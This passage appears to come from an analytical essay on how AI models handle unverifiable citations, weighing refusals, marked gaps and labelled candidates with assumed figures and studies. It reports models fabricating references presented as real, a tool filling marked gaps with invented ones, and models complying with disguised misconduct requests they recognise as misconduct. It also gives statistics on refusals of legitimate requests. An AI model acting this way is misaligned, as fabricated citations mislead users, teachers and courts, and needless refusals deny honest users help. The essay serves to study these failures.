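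The partial answers in that study were deliberately vague and did not indicate that anything had been left out. A draft with marked gaps gives the user more text but also shows what is missing, so its ratings could be higher or lower. Ratings are also a poor measure of how well a reply serves the user. Participants liked full answers best even when playing someone with a harmful motive, and the lecturer might be pleased with a list of invented references until someone checked them.

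How a model words a refusal also matters. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites earlier work in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. If a model refuses but suggests searching for studies of compiler logs, the lecturer at least knows where to start. A marked gap that describes the missing source gives the same advice next to the sentence that needs the citation.

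The lecturer also loses time after a refusal. Suppose the lecturer needs 30 minutes to write the paragraph, 15 minutes to find each source and 5 minutes to look up a source the model has named. After a refusal, the paragraph and its five sources take 105 minutes. With a draft that names two real papers and marks three gaps, the sources take 55 minutes. The draft therefore saves 50 minutes, or less if a claim is wrong and the lecturer has to rewrite the sentence.

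### Twenty remembered references

The next example, whose figures are all assumed, compares the responses by the errors that reach the final text. A model recalls one reference for each of twenty claims, and four of the references are false. If it presents all twenty as finished citations, the user leaves eight unchecked. If it labels them as unverified candidates, the user leaves two unchecked. If it leaves bare gaps, the user finds sources for eighteen claims and leaves the other two unsourced.

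The 40% is loosely based on the share of authors in the GhostCite survey who paste bibliography entries without checking them, and the 10% is a guess. The example also assumes that checking always catches a false reference and that the user then finds a real source. The times come from the lecturer's case.

| Response | False references filed | Claims left without a source | Time spent on sources |
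|---|---|---|---|
| Finished citations | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 0 | 96 minutes |
| Unverified candidates | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0 | 144 minutes |
| Bare gaps | 0 | 2 | 270 minutes |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 300 minutes, plus the writing |

Ranking the responses requires judging how bad an unsupported claim is compared with a false reference. If a false reference does 1 unit of harm and an unsupported claim does w units, finished citations do 1.6 units of harm, candidates 0.4 and bare gaps 2w. At w = 0.5, bare gaps do 1 unit, so candidates do the least harm and finished citations the most.

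Bare gaps do less harm than candidates if w is below 0.2. It may be that low for a court brief, where one invented case can lead to a fine and an unsupported sentence may only weaken the argument. If w is above 0.8, bare gaps do more harm than even the finished citations. It might be that high for a leaflet on drug doses, because a wrong dose can hurt someone whether or not it has a reference.

Labels help only if users check more because of them. If users leave 25% of the candidates unchecked, candidates do as much harm as bare gaps at w = 0.5. If users leave 40% unchecked, the labels have no effect.

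The model's accuracy matters just as much. If only 1% of its references were false, finished citations would do 0.08 units of harm, while bare gaps would still do 1 unit. Each extra check would catch a false reference one time in a hundred on average, compared with one in five in the original example. A model this accurate should cite what it remembers and leave gaps only where it remembers nothing.

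Marking only some of the references can also backfire, because readers may assume that the model has checked the rest. Suppose the model labels half of the twenty references, and the user leaves 10% of those unchecked but 90% of the others. If three of the four false references have labels, 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2 of them reach the final text, compared with 1.6 without any labels. If only two have labels, 2.0 reach it, which is worse than using no labels. A model that sorts its references badly should therefore label all of them.

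The table is based on the assumption that users who get a refusal do the work alone. Some will instead ask another chatbot that cites from memory without marks. If more than a quarter of refused users do this, and that chatbot is just as inaccurate, refusals lead to more false references on average than labelled candidates do.

### Claims that may have no source

A marked gap lets a writer state a claim first and look for support afterwards. The user may then search for a paper that supports the claim and ignore those that contradict it. If no good source exists, the user would have been better off with a weaker claim or none.

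The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, raised this possibility in March 2026. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Bush (2026) sanctioned two lawyers whose briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. In a footnote, he quoted an earlier ruling that AI is more likely to invent sources when "little to no existing authorities" clearly satisfy the request, as when a lawyer wants a citation for an unsupported principle of law. He did not apply this to *Whiting* because he thought some real case law might have supported the appeal.

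A model that has no source for an assertion can leave a marked gap. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, leaves out this option. It suggests that a fake case may itself show that an assertion has no merit, because the software "has no other option but to make up a cite".

Naboulsi's experiment partly supports the court's remark. When he asked his questions without further instructions, the third that had no correct source produced about 55% of the answers with a fabricated citation. If only one question in ten had lacked a correct source, with the rest split evenly between well-known and little-cited sources, that share would have been about 21%. An invented reference is therefore a reason to doubt a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

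A gap can be a similar warning, because the model may have found no source for the same reason. The lecturer should first ask whether the claim is true, and the wording of the mark can help. A mark reading "counts of error types in compiler logs" leaves the result open, while "a study showing that missing brackets cause most failures" encourages the lecturer to look only for sources that agree.

If the search finds nothing, the lecturer can weaken the sentence to "A missing bracket or semicolon can stop a program from compiling" and demonstrate it in class with a short program. This loses the original claim about how often such errors occur. If a legal argument depends on a principle that nobody can source, weakening the sentence may not be enough, and the lawyer may have to drop the argument.

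If a model weakens a doubtful claim without telling the user, the draft could lose an important, well-documented finding just because the model could not supply the citation. Marking the gap lets the user decide whether to weaken the claim. When the model cannot describe what evidence would support the claim, it should weaken the claim itself and tell the user.

### Marks that readers learn to ignore

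A page with twenty marks is tiring to read, and most checks will seem unnecessary because most candidates are real. In the example, a user who checks the first five candidates has a 28% chance of finding all five real. If they then decide the model is reliable and skip the other fifteen, they will file all four false references.

Looking up the references in a database before the user sees the draft would reduce this problem. The user could then start with the references that the software did not find. The model should also avoid marking sentences that need no source.

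If most sentences in a draft still need marks, the model probably has too little information about the subject to write a useful text. It could instead provide an outline with a list of questions to research, or request sources from the user. This is close to a refusal, but it gives the user somewhere to start.

### Candidates for users who will not check

A named candidate can influence a user even when it is labeled as unchecked. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to read written cases of acute respiratory failure and decide how to treat the patients. The condition has three common causes, and an AI system scored how likely each one was.

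The clinicians first worked without the AI. One group then saw all the AI's scores, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the software hid the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table shows the results for the causes with unreliable scores.

| | No AI | Unreliable score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
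| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the unreliable scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more necessary ones than they did without the AI. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Readers could similarly take a bare gap to mean that no source exists, and cut a sound claim. The 78 clinicians who had used such tools before missed hardly any more necessary treatments than they did without the AI, so practice may help. That comparison was exploratory, and these clinicians differed from the rest in age and profession.

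The earlier *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with wildlife conservation data. People made significantly better judgments when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction.

Both experiments support hiding a guess that is probably wrong, but most of the references a model remembers may be right. About 89% of the scores that Jabbour and colleagues withheld were wrong, compared with 20% of the references in the example. Hiding all twenty references would keep out four false ones but also lose sixteen correct ones. Described gaps are the better choice when most of a model's remembered references are false, as in several studies of citing from memory.

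The choice also depends on how much time the user has. Someone who plans to spend a week on a literature review can use the candidates as leads. If the user says the text is due in ten minutes, the model should leave the candidates out, because the user is unlikely to check them.

### Requests for references meant to deceive

The student who has read four sources and wants six invented ones would deceive the teacher, who marks the essay assuming the sources exist. The student cannot consent to this on the teacher's behalf. A forged bibliography would likewise deceive an editor, and forged cases would deceive a judge. A forgery can also harm the people it names. Bush cites earlier rulings for the point that invented cases can damage the reputation of the judges and courts named as their authors.

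A model can still help the student write the essay honestly. It can draft the text from the four sources, mark the claims that need more support and describe what would fill each gap. With a search tool, it can look for six real sources that the student still has time to read. It can also help the student write to the teacher to ask for more time.

The model should refuse when no honest part of the request remains. If the student has already finished the essay and asks only for six invented entries that will fool the teacher, a marked gap would not help with any legitimate task, so the model should decline and can offer to find real sources. It should also decline if the student accepts a draft with gaps and then asks it to invent sources to fill them.

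Models often fail to refuse when a request hides its purpose. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) contains 270 scenarios about research ethics, each with four requests for help with misconduct, from blatant to well disguised, and one legitimate request. The 16 models tested refused 79.4% of the most blatant requests and 28.3% of the best disguised. The scenarios cover ten areas, from fabrication to peer review, so these rates are not specific to forged references. Between 66% and 83% of the refusals, depending on how open the request was, also guided the user towards a legitimate alternative. A draft with marked gaps would do the same but give the user more of the requested work.

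Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a similar test, in which all 13 models could help with academic fraud or junk science. The Claude models were the most resistant when researchers asked repeatedly.

Models often seem to recognise misconduct even when they help with it. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) asked eight models whether fulfilling each request would be misconduct. For the best disguised requests, the models said yes 91% of the time, but they refused only about a third of these requests when asked to carry them out. Rephrasing an instruction as a question about whether the act was acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. A model may therefore give a student six invented sources even though it might have said no if asked whether adding them was acceptable.

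Telling the models to assess the request before answering raised refusals of requests for misconduct from 58% to 87%, and refusals of legitimate requests from 2% to 6%. Reminding them of the principles of responsible research raised these rates to 86% and 4%.

Those small increases would affect many users if few requests were dishonest. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests for references come from forgers and the rest from honest users. At the rates in the study, telling the model to assess each request first would stop about three more forgers and turn away about 40 more honest users. The reminder would also stop about three more forgers, but would turn away about 20 more honest users.

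A marked gap avoids much of this trade-off because the model does not have to guess why someone wants five references. Every user gets the same obviously unfinished draft. An honest user can finish it, while a forger has to ask openly for fake references or invent them without the model's help.

### Invented references that deceive nobody

Some tasks require invented references, and a marked gap would spoil the result. A novelist writing about a fictional scholar needs a bibliography with complete entries. A guide to a citation style needs a complete sample entry. A programmer testing software that reads references needs dozens of them, including some with deliberate mistakes. Shi and colleagues used such entries to test citation checkers.

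In all these cases, the people who use the references know they aren't evidence. That can change if someone copies an entry into another document or leaves a sample entry in a template. The model can reduce this risk by using an obviously made-up author in a formatting sample and by putting test data in a file whose name says it is test data. It should also avoid attributing an invented work to a real researcher unless the task requires it.

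Someone who wants to pass off invented references as real could claim to be writing a novel. The model can put a heading such as "Invented references for a fictional scholar" above the list, which would hardly inconvenience a novelist. The heading would not prevent deception, because a student could delete it. If the student has already mentioned an essay and a deadline, there is good reason to doubt the story about a novel.

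### Who is responsible when a mark disappears

If a user deletes "[source needed]" and hands in the claim, most of the responsibility lies with the user, because the mark showed what was missing and the user chose to present the text as finished. The user also has information that the model lacks, such as who will read the text and how much depends on it. Courts already hold lawyers responsible in this way. Bush quotes an earlier ruling that no court filing should contain a citation the lawyer has not personally read and verified, whether it came from AI or any other source.

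Most respondents to the survey by Xu and colleagues also held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations, and only 2.1% named the developers of AI tools. The question covered only primary responsibility, so the answers do not show how many respondents would also give developers a smaller share.

The argument for giving developers such a share is that they decide how easily a mark gets lost. A developer may hide the mark in a comment that doesn't print, or sell an editing tool that fills the gap with an invented reference, as GPT-4o did with Hancock's reminders. Developers can also foresee that some users will be in a hurry. A change to the tool can protect all its users at once, while a warning relies on each user to be careful every time. Xu and colleagues recommend that tools clearly separate retrieved sources from generated ones and prompt users to verify citations before finalising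 a text.

Users who paid for a writing assistant can fairly complain about having to check its work if it presents invented citations as finished ones, but their complaint is much weaker if the tool has marked each doubtful citation. Developers cannot transfer all the responsibility to users with a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because such a warning does not show which references to check.

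Holding developers partly responsible need not reduce the user's responsibility. A lawyer who files an invented case is fully answerable to the court, even if a badly designed tool removed the mark, and the developer can still be at fault for the design. This responsibility is professional and moral; whether the lawyer could recover money from the developer is a separate legal question.

How responsibility is divided also depends on what the user could understand. An experienced lawyer who deletes a mark knows what it means, but a litigant without a lawyer may take "verify" for a formatting note, especially if the developer advertises that the tool produces documents ready to file. The developer then bears more of the responsibility, because it sold the tool to people who could not be expected to understand its warnings.

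Sometimes the user asks the model to remove the marks, perhaps for a good reason, such as wanting a clean copy to read aloud. The text belongs to the user, so the model can comply, but it should say how many claims still lack a source and list them separately. If the user then files the clean copy without looking at the list, the developer has done what it reasonably could.
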